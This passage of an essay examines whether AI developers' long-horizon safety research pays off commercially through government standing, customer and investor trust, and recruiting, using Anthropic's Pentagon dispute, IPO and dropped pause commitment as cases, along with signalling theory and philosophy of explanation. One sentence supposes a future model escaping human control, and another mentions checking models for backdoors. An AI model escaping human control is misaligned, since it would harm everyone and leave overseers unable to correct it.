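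The dispute limits how much official goodwill the research could have earned, because whatever goodwill Anthropic had built up did not outweigh one contract term. The research may have reduced the damage from the dispute. Mythos alone explains the April talks at the White House well enough, though a company without the research might not have had them.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. A company that cared only about contracts could keep its safety researchers, accept every lawful use and say little in public. Its research would look just like Anthropic's to outsiders, and its standing with the Pentagon would probably be excellent.

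### Governments outside the United States

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observed that the fight could not happen the same way in Europe. The European Union has no defence ministry that buys for all its members, so a company that quarrelled with one country's armed forces could still sell to the others. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

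The EU offers developers of civilian models something close to lighter treatment on fixed terms. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission promised a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty to companies that sign and comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused. Long-horizon research may make it easier to comply with the code's safety chapter, but Mistral signed without being known for such research.

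Britain offers better evidence that safety research builds standing with governments. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with Anthropic among the backers. Officials and a company were cooperating on long-term research, which a lobbyist could not have arranged if the company had no researchers to point to. This shows fairly deep access to government, but it may never bring Anthropic a contract or milder regulation, and nothing so far suggests that it has.

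Some of the warmest relations between governments and AI companies have had little to do with safety. In February 2025 President Macron urged the French to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, and France's armed forces ministry later signed a framework agreement with the company. Also that February, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with China's leading business people. Both governments wanted a strong AI company of their own, and Mistral and DeepSeek, which both received failing safety grades, did not need an interpretability team to fill that role.

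## Trust of business customers and investors

Few customers can examine a supplier as closely as the Pentagon examined Anthropic. A bank can check whether a model summarizes contracts correctly, but it can't easily tell how the model would behave in untested situations or whether the developer would hold back a dangerous release. Customers and investors may therefore judge a developer partly by what it spends on safety. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic for investors, claims that the company's published safety research helped make it the default choice in regulated industries.

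### How research could work as a signal

The economist Michael Spence explained how a costly signal works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see which applicants are able. Able workers produce 2 units of value and the others produce 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but able workers find it easier, so y units of education cost them y/2 and cost everyone else y. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises anyone's pay by 1, so able workers do it if y*/2 is less than 1, and the others don't if y* is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers can rely on the diploma to identify able workers.

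The signal works only because it costs the less able more. With safety research, that difference has to come from the research's other benefits to the company. A careful company wants to use the findings, while a careless one only wants to look careful. Suppose a team costs $100 million a year, and its findings are worth $60 million to the careful company and nothing to the careless one. The signal then costs the careful company a net $40 million and the careless one the full $100 million. If buyers' trust is worth $70 million a year, only the careful company will fund a team. If trust is worth $300 million, both have reason to fund one, so buyers can't tell them apart by whether they have a team.

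For a large developer, trust could easily be worth more than the team costs. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the amended prospectus. At that rate, a 1% rise in sales would add about $100 million a year to adjusted profit. If a reputation for care raised sales by 5%, a careless company of the same size could earn enough by imitating the careful one to pay for five such teams. To stand out, the careful company would have to enlarge its own team until imitation was no longer profitable. Impressing customers with research might therefore take a big team, while a small one may be enough to impress recruits.

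Buyers also have to see the signal. In Spence's model, employers look at every diploma, but a purchasing manager probably doesn't read interpretability papers or know how many people wrote them. Buyers may still hear about the research through journalists, analysts or a report card like the Future of Life Institute's. They usually get only a general impression that one developer is "the safety company", and a developer can create that impression with speeches as well as with research.

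Even buyers who see the signal may not care much about what it reveals. A company that buys an unreliable coding assistant is harmed directly. If a future model escapes human control, the harm falls on everyone, including companies that chose a careful supplier. One customer's choice makes almost no difference to that danger, so a self-interested customer would pay very little to reduce it. Long-horizon research would impress such a customer only as a hint about something that affects it directly, such as how the developer treats its clients' data. Burbano's online workers seem to have read the charity message this way.

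Meta's behaviour is a reason to doubt that safety research earns much trust from customers. Meta could easily afford a long-horizon safety team but has never been known for one. In Spence's model, a company doesn't send a signal when it costs too much. That is unlikely to be true of Meta, which more likely expects little in return.

Customers could also ask developers to promise to pay for damage their products cause. Such a promise costs a company little if its product is safe and a great deal if it isn't, which is the difference in cost that a signal requires in Spence's model. Large AI developers already promise to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output. If a developer extended that promise to damage done by an agent that ignored its instructions, buyers would learn more from the promise than from the developer's research budget.

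### What business buyers check

Business customers ask about safety, but mostly about their own. They want to know how often a model makes things up, who can see their data, and whether using the model would break their industry's rules. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found that start-ups were more worried about cybersecurity than about existential risk.

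Customers sometimes object to a safety measure that protects other people. Anthropic wants to monitor traffic to its most powerful models to detect misuse, including by thieves who have stolen a customer's login details. But many businesses want zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no record of what they send. Mowshowitz lists data retention on Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

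When a safeguard got in customers' way, they bargained over it and Anthropic compromised. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that still looks for misuse but stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. More than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care and law helped develop it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. All of this is product safety work, which a supplier with no interpretability team could also have done.

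Long-horizon research might one day help buyers run their own checks, as it might help the Pentagon look for backdoors. American lenders, for example, must tell applicants why they were refused credit, so banks might pay for interpretability as a product feature if it could reliably show why a model advised against a loan.

Business customers also care about price, and more of them seem to be noticing it. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in one month. Nolan reported that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If a reputation for care had added 1% to sales, it would have brought in about $170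 million in the same quarter. That would be enough to pay for the invented company's team, but it would be hard to detect among price changes of that size.

### What buyers tell surveys

Investors in AI companies paid for the best-known surveys of business buyers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for its 2024 report on generative AI in business. As reasons for changing models, 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities.

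This is the strongest survey evidence for the argument, but it is weak. Menlo combined security and safety in one answer, so respondents who chose it may have been thinking only of data leaks. The four figures are also so close that their order could be due to chance. Menlo profits if people believe that careful suppliers win customers, though nothing suggests that it distorted the results.

In Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year, and only 11% had changed supplier. For a 2025 report, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, asked 100 chief information officers about their buying criteria. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability.

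Bain, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI projects, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios. These small savings explain why buyers have become more careful with money, but not why they prefer one model to another.

None of these surveys separates long-horizon research from other safety work. A better survey would describe two suppliers with the same price, performance and data terms, only one of which has an interpretability team, and ask buyers how much more they would pay to use the supplier that has one. Even then, people may exaggerate how much they would pay for a good cause.

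### What the prospectus shows about customers

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 deserves more weight than an interview or an advertisement, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that its "safety-focused positioning" may draw enterprises, but only in a conditional clause of a risk warning, so it made no firm claim that safety helps sell Claude. "Positioning" also covers much more than research, including Amodei's speeches and the company's limits on military use.

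Anthropic made a firmer claim about its product in its IPO filing, which Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, read as the company's account of why businesses choose Claude. They choose it partly because it is built to follow written rules about safety and honesty, which counts as product safety work, and partly because Claude Opus 5.5 does the same task for about 40% less than Opus 5. Rijo also found 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, while Claude Enterprise office users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Much of the money therefore seems to come from software work, where a programmer can see fairly quickly whether a model is any good.

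According to the prospectus, models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. If customers had come mainly for Anthropic's character, which changes slowly, they would have had less reason to care how new a model was. The figure suggests that they come for capability, and that a developer that stopped releasing better models would soon be in trouble, however good its safety research.

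But the figure only shows which model customers use, not why they use Anthropic's. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, buyers upgraded within the same supplier six times as often as they switched suppliers. A bank might have picked Anthropic years ago because it seemed responsible, then moved to each new Claude. All its spending would count towards the 80%, even though it was Anthropic's customer because of trust.

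Changes in growth are somewhat better evidence, because the company's reputation for safety probably changed less between spring and autumn than the quality of its models did. Revenue grew by about 144% (nearly $7 billion) in the second quarter and 47% (more than $5 billion) in the third, so the percentages exaggerate the slowdown. Mowshowitz blames it partly on models that people disliked, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and on OpenAI's impressive Astra. His explanation is about models and data terms, and it could hold even if customers' views of how careful Anthropic is hadn't changed.

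### Dropping the promise to pause

If customers and investors reward a company for being careful, they should punish it for becoming less careful. Anthropic gave them an occasion to do so in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Those commitments were part of its responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic still lists among its voluntary commitments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on.

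Any loss of customers was too small to show in Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which rose from less than $5 billion at the start of the year to $11.6 billion in the spring. By June, private investors valued the company at $965 billion. Rolfes (2026) set out to test that valuation in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook.

This is evidence that the promise itself did not bring in much business. It is weaker evidence about reputation in general, because many customers may never have heard of the promise, and those who had might have doubted it from the start. A company that promises to pause loses nothing until it has to do so, so by Spence's reasoning a careless company could have made the same promise.

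Anthropic also sent the opposite signal in the same week, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its government business. Consumers reacted at once. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day, when Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% that same day, just after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

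These figures show more clearly than any others that a costly act of restraint can win customers. But they cover people downloading a free app, some of whom may have wanted to punish OpenAI or been curious about a company in the news. These people were also impressed by a refusal to sell, not by interpretability research. Among business customers, any gain from the refusal and any loss from the dropped promise would have come in the same quarter as new models, which made a bigger difference than either.

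### Investors who cared about safety, and investors who may not have

Anthropic's focus on safety helped it raise money when it was small. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to effective altruism, led the next round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic had no product on sale, so these investors were backing its founders and research plans, which included interpretability.

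That is probably the clearest case of safety research bringing in capital. It may even have been decisive, since a company has to pay for its first models before it can sell any. But both men also stood to make a great deal of money, and the two rounds together raised less than 1% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November 2026.

Later investors had other evidence to consider. Rolfes scored Anthropic on how well it could hold off competitors, and supported the score with Anthropic's lead on a coding benchmark. An investor may still value safety research as protection against lawsuits or a disaster that brings strict new laws. But investors might also have welcomed the end of the promise to pause, because a company that may have to stop selling its best product is a riskier investment. Ending the promise could therefore have raised Anthropic's share price, even though it lost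 the company the respect of safety researchers.

### The November statement and the share sale

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and racing to build AI that improves itself, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition.

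The signatories wanted very different things. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and almost certainly did not sign because he wanted longer pauses. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out the center's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Someone could agree with all of these charges and still think well of Anthropic's interpretability research.

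Both the critics and the people who defend the research as good business assume that a reputation for safety brings in money. But the critics' statement is an accusation and includes no figures on customers or investors won that way.

Investors still bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has ever raised by going public. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

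The timing of the statement makes it hard to conclude that investors don't care whether Anthropic is safe. Banks collect orders for a new share over days or weeks and normally set the price the evening before trading, so most buyers had decided before they could read the statement. They had also seen harsher warnings in the prospectus, where the company said its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported, so they would have learned little from a statement repeating that the work was dangerous.

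Economists usually measure the effect of bad news by comparing a share's movement with what they would expect given the rest of the market. Anthropic's shares had no earlier stock market price to compare with. Prediction markets offered a rough substitute, and Mowshowitz noted that the company's implied value on them fell by about 4% after its third-quarter revenue came out. On the first day of trading, the shares fell 13% between the opening and the close, so nobody could have detected the effect if the statement had cost Anthropic 1% of its value, or about $15 billion. The 17% gain over the offer price was also unremarkable, since new American shares have risen by nearly 19% on average on their first day since 1980, according to records kept by the economist Jay Ritter.

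Small investors are likely to depend most on signals, because they can't question managers or hire analysts. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for them. But they had few ways to express a preference for a careful developer. Anyone who buys shares in Google or Meta is also investing in a huge advertising business, and OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027. OpenAI's chief executive said the week of the IPO that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply.

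## When a commercial explanation can no longer be tested

There is no clear evidence in any of the four channels that long-horizon research pays for itself. But someone who holds the broad version of the commercial-demand explanation can always point to another channel. If recruits care more about a company's leaders than about its interpretability team, the team may still impress officials. If officials turn against the company, the team may impress customers, and if customers look only at price, it may at least keep good engineers from leaving. Each suggestion is reasonable alone, but together they make it hard to imagine what a company could do that would show the explanation to be wrong.

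### The objection, step by step

Set out in full, the objection goes like this:

1. The broad version counts any benefit to the company as commercial.
2. Every research team brings its company some benefit of this kind.
3. When a company keeps its team, a supporter can therefore name a benefit and say that the company kept the team for it.
4. When a company closes its team, the supporter can say that the benefit had disappeared or no longer covered the cost.
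5. Companies can only keep their teams or close them, so nothing they do counts against the explanation.
6. If no outcome could count against the explanation, a surviving team is not evidence for it either.

Every team almost certainly brings some benefit. Fifty clever people will eventually write a paper that a journalist likes, or make the company a more interesting place to work. But a benefit can explain a budget only if it is large enough to matter, and a team can attract recruits without attracting $100 million worth of them.

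Explaining why a company closed a safety team takes more guesswork. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a supporter of the commercial explanation could have said that the team no longer paid off because rivals had similar ones, or because the chips it wanted had become more valuable elsewhere. Either may be true. But if the closure is the only evidence that the payoff had fallen, the reasoning is circular.

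A commercial explanation can be tested if someone measures the payoff before managers decide whether to keep the team. Keeping a team whose payoff had vanished would then count against the explanation, as would closing one that earned far more than it cost. The objection that nothing a company does could count against the explanation therefore goes too far. The problem arises when supporters infer the payoff from the decision itself. They could avoid this by measuring the payoff separately, but that is hard in practice because an effect big enough to pay for the team may not be detectable even in the company's own staff records.

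### When "demand" covered almost everything

Economists have had a similar argument about innovation. In the 1960s, researchers from several disciplines began to explain new technology by market demand, according to *Pushes and Pulls*, a history of the idea. Studies of individual firms seemed to confirm this explanation, and people cited them in debates about how governments should encourage innovation. If demand from buyers leads to inventions, a government has less reason to pay for basic science.

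*The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) reviewed these studies and found many of their conclusions invalid. Most of the studies defined "demand factors" so broadly that they included influences other than market demand. In economics, market demand means roughly how much of something buyers would purchase at each price. An engineer who redesigns a process because a machine keeps breaking down is meeting a need, but no buyer has asked for anything. A study that counts every such need as demand will find demand behind nearly every innovation, because people rarely invent things that meet no need.

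AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, lists other faults in the studies. Some chose their cases by outcome, left out basic research, or looked at how innovations spread rather than how they began. An innovation that sold well must have had buyers, so a sample of commercial successes will always make demand look decisive. Studying only the safety teams that still exist is the same mistake, because managers have approved of all of them so far and it is easy to list reasons why they might. A fairer sample would include the teams that companies closed and the ones they decided not to start.

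Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand and the supply of new knowledge were both crucial, and objected to crediting only one of them. The dispute continued after their paper. In *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success*, Chidamber and Kon (1994) examined eight key studies and judged the research as a whole inconclusive.

Their complaint applies most directly to AI safety research when people use evidence for the narrow version of the commercial explanation to support the broad one. The growth of training on human ratings fits the narrow version. Someone who then widens "commercial" to include reputation may keep citing that growth, although it is no evidence that reputation has ever produced a commercial return.

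### How to widen a concept without emptying it

Widening a concept is often the right thing to do, and Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, explained how to do it well. Political scientists at the time wanted to compare many more countries, but most of their vocabulary came from the West. In an example Sartori took from the sociologist Neil Smelser, "civil service" is useless for describing a society without a formal state. "Administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits more still. Each wider term drops some attribute, such as the link with the modern state, but what remains is precise. Sartori called this climbing a ladder of abstraction.

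He called it conceptual stretching when people apply a word to more and more things without saying which attribute they have dropped. In one of his examples, some theorists tried to explain all of politics by the activity of groups but never said what a group was not. A concept without limits, he wrote, "always applies by definition". Researchers who took up the theory had to fall back on ordinary, concrete groups, so their findings had little to do with it.

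Narrow commercial demand involves a customer, a product and money, while an indirect payoff requires only the money. This is a sound step up Sartori's ladder of abstraction because plenty of teams could still fail to meet the definition. For example, a team that costs $100 million and brings in $40 million doesn't pay for itself.

A commercial explanation becomes hard to test when its supporters also stop requiring a financial benefit, and count a pleasanter culture or a better reputation among scientists whether or not it ever earns or saves money. It is then hard to describe a team that wouldn't count as commercial. Even a founder's pride in the research would qualify, since a proud founder presumably works harder. More data wouldn't help because, as Sartori pointed out, researchers can't measure something until they have decided what it is.

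### Repairs that predict something and repairs that don't

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar complaint about the psychological theories he met as a young man in Vienna. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, because one man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper thought it was a weakness that the theory fitted every case, though this impressed Adler's admirers, because a scientific theory has to rule something out.

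Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, stressed that scientists rarely give up a theory the first time it fails, and that they are often right to persist. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they proposed that an unknown planet was pulling at it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Mercury strayed too, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals protected Newton's theory from an awkward fact, but they also gave astronomers somewhere to look.

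Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its additions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what people already know. Suppose recruits lose interest in a company's safety research, but the company keeps the team anyway. A supporter of the broad version may reply that the team now serves to reassure governments. This reply is reasonable if the supporter also predicts, for example, that the company will start sending its researchers to brief officials and will cut the team if a government that wants caution loses power. Without such a prediction, the reply only explains away the company's decision to keep the team.

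People who believe that all action is selfish often defend their view with repairs of the second sort. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, they say that he did what he wanted, or that he couldn't have lived with himself otherwise. *Interests and science studies*, a philosophical chapter on explaining behaviour by interests, accepts that this is trivially true, because people's interests always depend on their own goals. But those goals can be anything. Someone who wants to save humankind has an interest in ending world hunger, and calling that interest selfish doesn't help predict what the person will do. The claim that people's goals are mostly selfish is substantive and needs its own argument.

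A similar overlap makes AI companies' motives hard to judge. Money helps with almost any goal, so founders who want above all to prevent a catastrophe still need revenue to train models and hire people to study them. Nearly everything they do can look good for the company to critics and good for the world to admirers. The same chapter points out that when an action serves two goals, its fit with either one doesn't show which was the reason. Identifying the reason requires cases in which the goals conflict.

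### Elster, Cohen and explaining things by their benefits

Two scholars sympathetic to Marxism, Jon Elster and the philosopher G. A. Cohen, argued about this kind of explanation around 1980. Marxists often said that schools and government agencies exist because they serve capitalism. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster (1984) objected that Marxists had made this claim impossible to refute, a case of "heads I win, tails you lose". If a government did something that hurt capitalists, Marxists said that it was protecting capitalists' long-term interests.

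Supporters of the broad version could also change who is supposed to benefit. Williams (2004) and other students, in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, a set of notes for a graduate seminar, describe Elster's complaint that Marxists could explain any state action by the interests of a single capitalist, of capitalists as a class, or of capital itself. Similarly, if a safety team doesn't benefit the company, supporters could suggest that it benefits the whole industry by keeping strict laws away, or the founders by making them famous.

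Supporters of a commercial explanation can also appeal to the long term, for example by treating the money Anthropic lost by holding back a model as an investment in its culture. Elster accepted this argument only when people plan to take a loss now for a later gain. Managers can plan this way, so a company may well be investing in its culture. But a supporter who says so needs some evidence of the plan, such as a budget paper that compares the expected gain with the cost.

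Other supporters would say that the team survives because it benefits the company, whether or not managers planned it that way. Philosophers call this a functional explanation. Giraffes, for example, have long necks because long necks help them feed, and those with longer necks left more young. Elster wanted social scientists to supply a similar mechanism by which the benefit keeps the practice going. He thought they usually "postulated rather than demonstrated" one, a phrase quoted in *Interests and science studies*.

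A company could have such a loop in two ways. Managers might notice that the team makes hiring easier and renew its budget for that reason, or they might renew it because they believe the team helps, without having seen the effect. If the effect is too small to stand out from ordinary staff turnover, only the second is possible. The relevant evidence is then what managers believed, and the benefit itself might not exist.

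Competition might also explain why companies have safety teams, if those with teams prospered and the others went under. According to Williams, Elster didn't object to explaining firms this way. But competition has to be harsh enough that having a safety team affects whether a company survives. A $100 million team would use less than a thousandth of Anthropic's cash each year. A useless team of that size wouldn't sink the company, and going without a useful one probably wouldn't either. Even where competition is harsh, it explains what firms in general are like, not why a particular firm did what it did.

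Cohen replied that people can know why something exists without knowing how it came about. Wolff's *Gerald Allan Cohen* recounts that Cohen compared his explanations to Darwin's, which don't require nature to have purposes. One can test Cohen's explanations by checking whether, in parallel cases, the practice appears where it would be useful and is missing where it would not. According to AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, Cohen had in mind laws of the form "if A would bring about B, then A occurs." For AI companies, the law might be that a company sets up a safety team whenever one would help it recruit.

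This is a fair reply, and it gives outsiders something to check without reading the minutes of managers' meetings. Elster answered that some other factor might be responsible. That worry fits AI companies well. Founders who are afraid of AI tend to hire people who share their fear. A safety team would please such a staff, but the founders would set one up even if it didn't. Safety teams would then appear just where they help with recruiting, as Cohen's law requires, even if no founder had thought about recruiting.

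Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms is a better basis for defending functional explanations than Cohen's laws are. That seems right for AI companies too. A supporter of the commercial explanation can deal with the problem of the fearful founders by showing that managers saw the hiring figures and raised the budget because of them, but not by showing only a pattern across companies.

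One of Cohen's own examples gives reason to doubt that a team's survival proves it is profitable. An air force flies suicide missions, which inspire reckless young people to enlist, and the new recruits keep the missions going. The practice survives because of its effects, though nobody benefits from it. A safety team might last in the same way if it attracts people who care about safety, and some of them rise to senior positions and protect its budget. Recruiting would then explain the team's survival, but the company could still be losing money on it every year.

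Elster also described a filter that is easier to test. Scientists ask a defence ministry to fund research they would have done anyway, and the ministry pays for the projects it expects to be useful. The resulting research serves military interests, although none of the scientists meant it to. Inside an AI company, researchers might propose projects that could prevent a disaster, and managers might approve the ones that would also impress recruits or customers. This would explain which safety research a company does, but not why it does any. If this explanation is right, managers choosing between two equally promising projects will usually pick the one that makes the better demonstration.

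While Cohen was writing his book on Marx's theory of history, he was sure that the theory was correct. Wolff reports that afterwards Cohen didn't know how to tell whether it was true, rather than thinking it was false.

### Two labs and four outcomes

An invented example shows how a vague explanation can seem successful. Lab A and Lab B each have a long-horizon safety team that has never contributed to a product. Three years later, Lab B has closed its team and Lab A has not.

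Suppose that people with different explanations had written down beforehand how likely each lab was to keep its team rather than close it. Someone who held the narrow version would see little reason to keep a team that sells nothing, and would give each lab a 0.1 chance of keeping it. Someone who thought that managers fund the research out of conviction would give each lab a 0.8 chance. A supporter of the broad version, who could imagine the payoffs turning out large or small, would give each lab a 0.5 chance.

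If the labs decide independently, the probability of what happened is the chance that Lab A keeps its team multiplied by the chance that Lab B closes its own. This probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the narrow version, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under conviction, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the broad version. An observer who had thought the three explanations equally likely should now put the broad version at 50%, conviction at 32% and the narrow version at 18%.

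The broad version wins, although its supporter never said which lab would do which, because the other two treated the labs alike and each was confidently wrong about one of them. Anyone who had given each lab even odds would also have scored 0.25, as would someone who believed that an irrelevant factor decides research budgets but had no idea in which direction. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that all labs behave alike, but not a reason to think that they respond to indirect payoffs.

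The supporter could have done better by learning something about the labs. Suppose Lab A hires mostly from people who care about safety, and Lab B doesn't. A sharpened broad version would then give a 0.8 chance that Lab A keeps its team and a 0.8 chance that Lab B closes its team. The table shows the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Narrow version | Conviction | Broad version, 0.5 to everything | Sharpened broad version |
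|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its team, B closes its own | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| A closes its team, B keeps its own | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Both keep their teams | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Both close their teams | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The sharpened version scores 0.64 if it is right about both labs and only 0.04 if it is wrong about both. That risk makes it worth testing. Over more labs, it doesn't have to be right every time. A supporter who assigns 0.8 to one outcome for each of ten labs beats the coin-tosser by getting at least seven right.

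Even a vague prediction can be tested. Someone who gives every team an even chance of surviving expects about 50 in 100 to survive, and is mistaken if 90 do. But someone who explains the result only afterwards can make the explanation fit any outcome. Once Lab A has kept its team, they say the payoff there was bound to be high, and they would have said the same about Lab B if it had kept its team instead.

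This amounts to giving each of the four outcomes in the table a probability of 1. Only one of them can happen, so their probabilities have to add up to 1, which leaves 0.25 for each if they are shared equally. Someone who could have explained any outcome equally well therefore deserves no more credit than the coin-tosser, however convincing the explanation sounds.

Old evidence can still provide a fair test as long as the outcome didn't influence the estimate being tested. For example, someone could use a company's hiring records to estimate what its team was worth in one year, without looking at what happened to the team the next year, and then check the estimate against it.

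### In defence of a broad explanation

Supporters of the broad version have good answers to much of this. Indirect benefits are real, and economists routinely count them. When one company buys another for more than its separate assets are worth, accountants record the difference as goodwill. Stern and Hedblom and colleagues each measured one such benefit. Arora and colleagues tested recruiting and signalling as the main reasons for corporate science and found evidence against both, so explanations that rely on indirect benefits can evidently fail.

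A broad commercial explanation would be acceptable if it made a definite prediction for each company. Newton's law of gravity is broad too, but it makes precise predictions for apples, tides and planets.

Insisting on a single channel could even be misleading. Suppose a team costs $100 million a year and brings in $30 million through each of the four channels. Someone who checks them one at a time will find that none covers the cost and may conclude that the company is being generous, even though together they bring in $120 million. Adding them up is legitimate as long as nobody counts the same engineer under both recruiting and retention.

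Explanations based on conviction can be stretched just as easily to fit whatever a company does. If managers keep a safety team, one can say they believe in its work, and if they close it, that they have found a better way to make AI safe. Selling to the military can be explained as gaining influence to use for good, and refusing the Pentagon's terms as standing by principle. Critics who reject the broad commercial explanation as untestable should hold the explanation they prefer to the same standard. *Interests and science studies* similarly criticizes Elster for demanding more of functional explanations in social science than of those in biology.

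Much of the difficulty in testing a commercial explanation also comes from secrecy. Outsiders can't see what a safety team costs or read the arguments over its budget, but the company's finance department can, so insiders can still test the explanation.

Even a very loose commercial explanation can suggest where to look. *Interests and science studies* distinguishes using interests to search for an explanation from offering them as the explanation. Asking what a company gains from its safety team might reveal, for example, that the team helps it understand its rivals' research. That would be useful to know even if it isn't why anyone pays for the team.

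These answers show that the broad version could be true and is testable in principle. But they don't justify concluding that a team paid for itself just because it survived.

### What a testable version has to state

A broad explanation is testable only if it specifies the channel, the size and timing of the payoff, and what would end the funding before anyone knows the outcome.

The claim that safety research helps with recruiting is too vague to test. A supporter should say which people respond to the research and how their response reaches whoever sets the budget. For example, engineers who train new models might accept more of a company's offers because of its interpretability team, and the managers who fund the team might see the acceptance figures every quarter. This supplies the feedback loop that Elster asked for. Naming the group in advance also keeps the supporter from switching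 to governments or customers once the engineers lose interest. A supporter who thinks several channels matter can name them all and say how much each contributes.

Estimates of the commercial benefit need a range narrow enough that they could be proved wrong. An estimate of between $1 million and $1 billion a year is compatible with anything a company might do with a $100 million team. Supporters of the commercial explanation should also exclude any benefit that a cheaper attraction, such as a famous hire, would have brought in.

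If supporters of a commercial explanation don't say when the payoff should arrive, its absence can never count against the explanation. An indirect payoff comes from having the team, not from its results, so it needn't wait even if the research takes decades to produce anything useful. Recruits who admire the team should be accepting offers now. A payoff from governments may reasonably take longer, perhaps until after an election, but supporters can say so in advance.

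The hardest part for supporters of a commercial explanation is naming an event that would end the funding by removing the payoff, without changing the reasons to worry about AI. One such event is every rival setting up a similar team. The company would then be expected to cut its team if the commercial explanation is right, and to keep it if its managers act from conviction.

A complete claim, with invented figures, might be that a company's interpretability team raises the share of model-training engineers who accept its offers from 50% to 60%, which is worth $150 million a year. The claim would also include a prediction that if the difference falls below two percentage points for two years running, the company will cut the team by at least half within the following year. Outsiders could check this roughly by surveying engineers who had received offers and counting the names on the team's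 papers. They would also have to check whether the company had cut its other research by as much, since a company short of money may cut everything.

Suppose a supporter of the commercial explanation gives such a cut a probability of 0.8, and someone who believes the managers act from conviction gives it 0.2. A cut would then quadruple the odds of the commercial explanation against conviction, and the absence of a cut would reduce them to a quarter. Three cuts at three companies would multiply the odds by 64, but only if the companies decided independently. The handful of frontier AI companies copy each other, so three cuts in the same year might be little stronger evidence than one.

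## Testing the explanation on what the companies did

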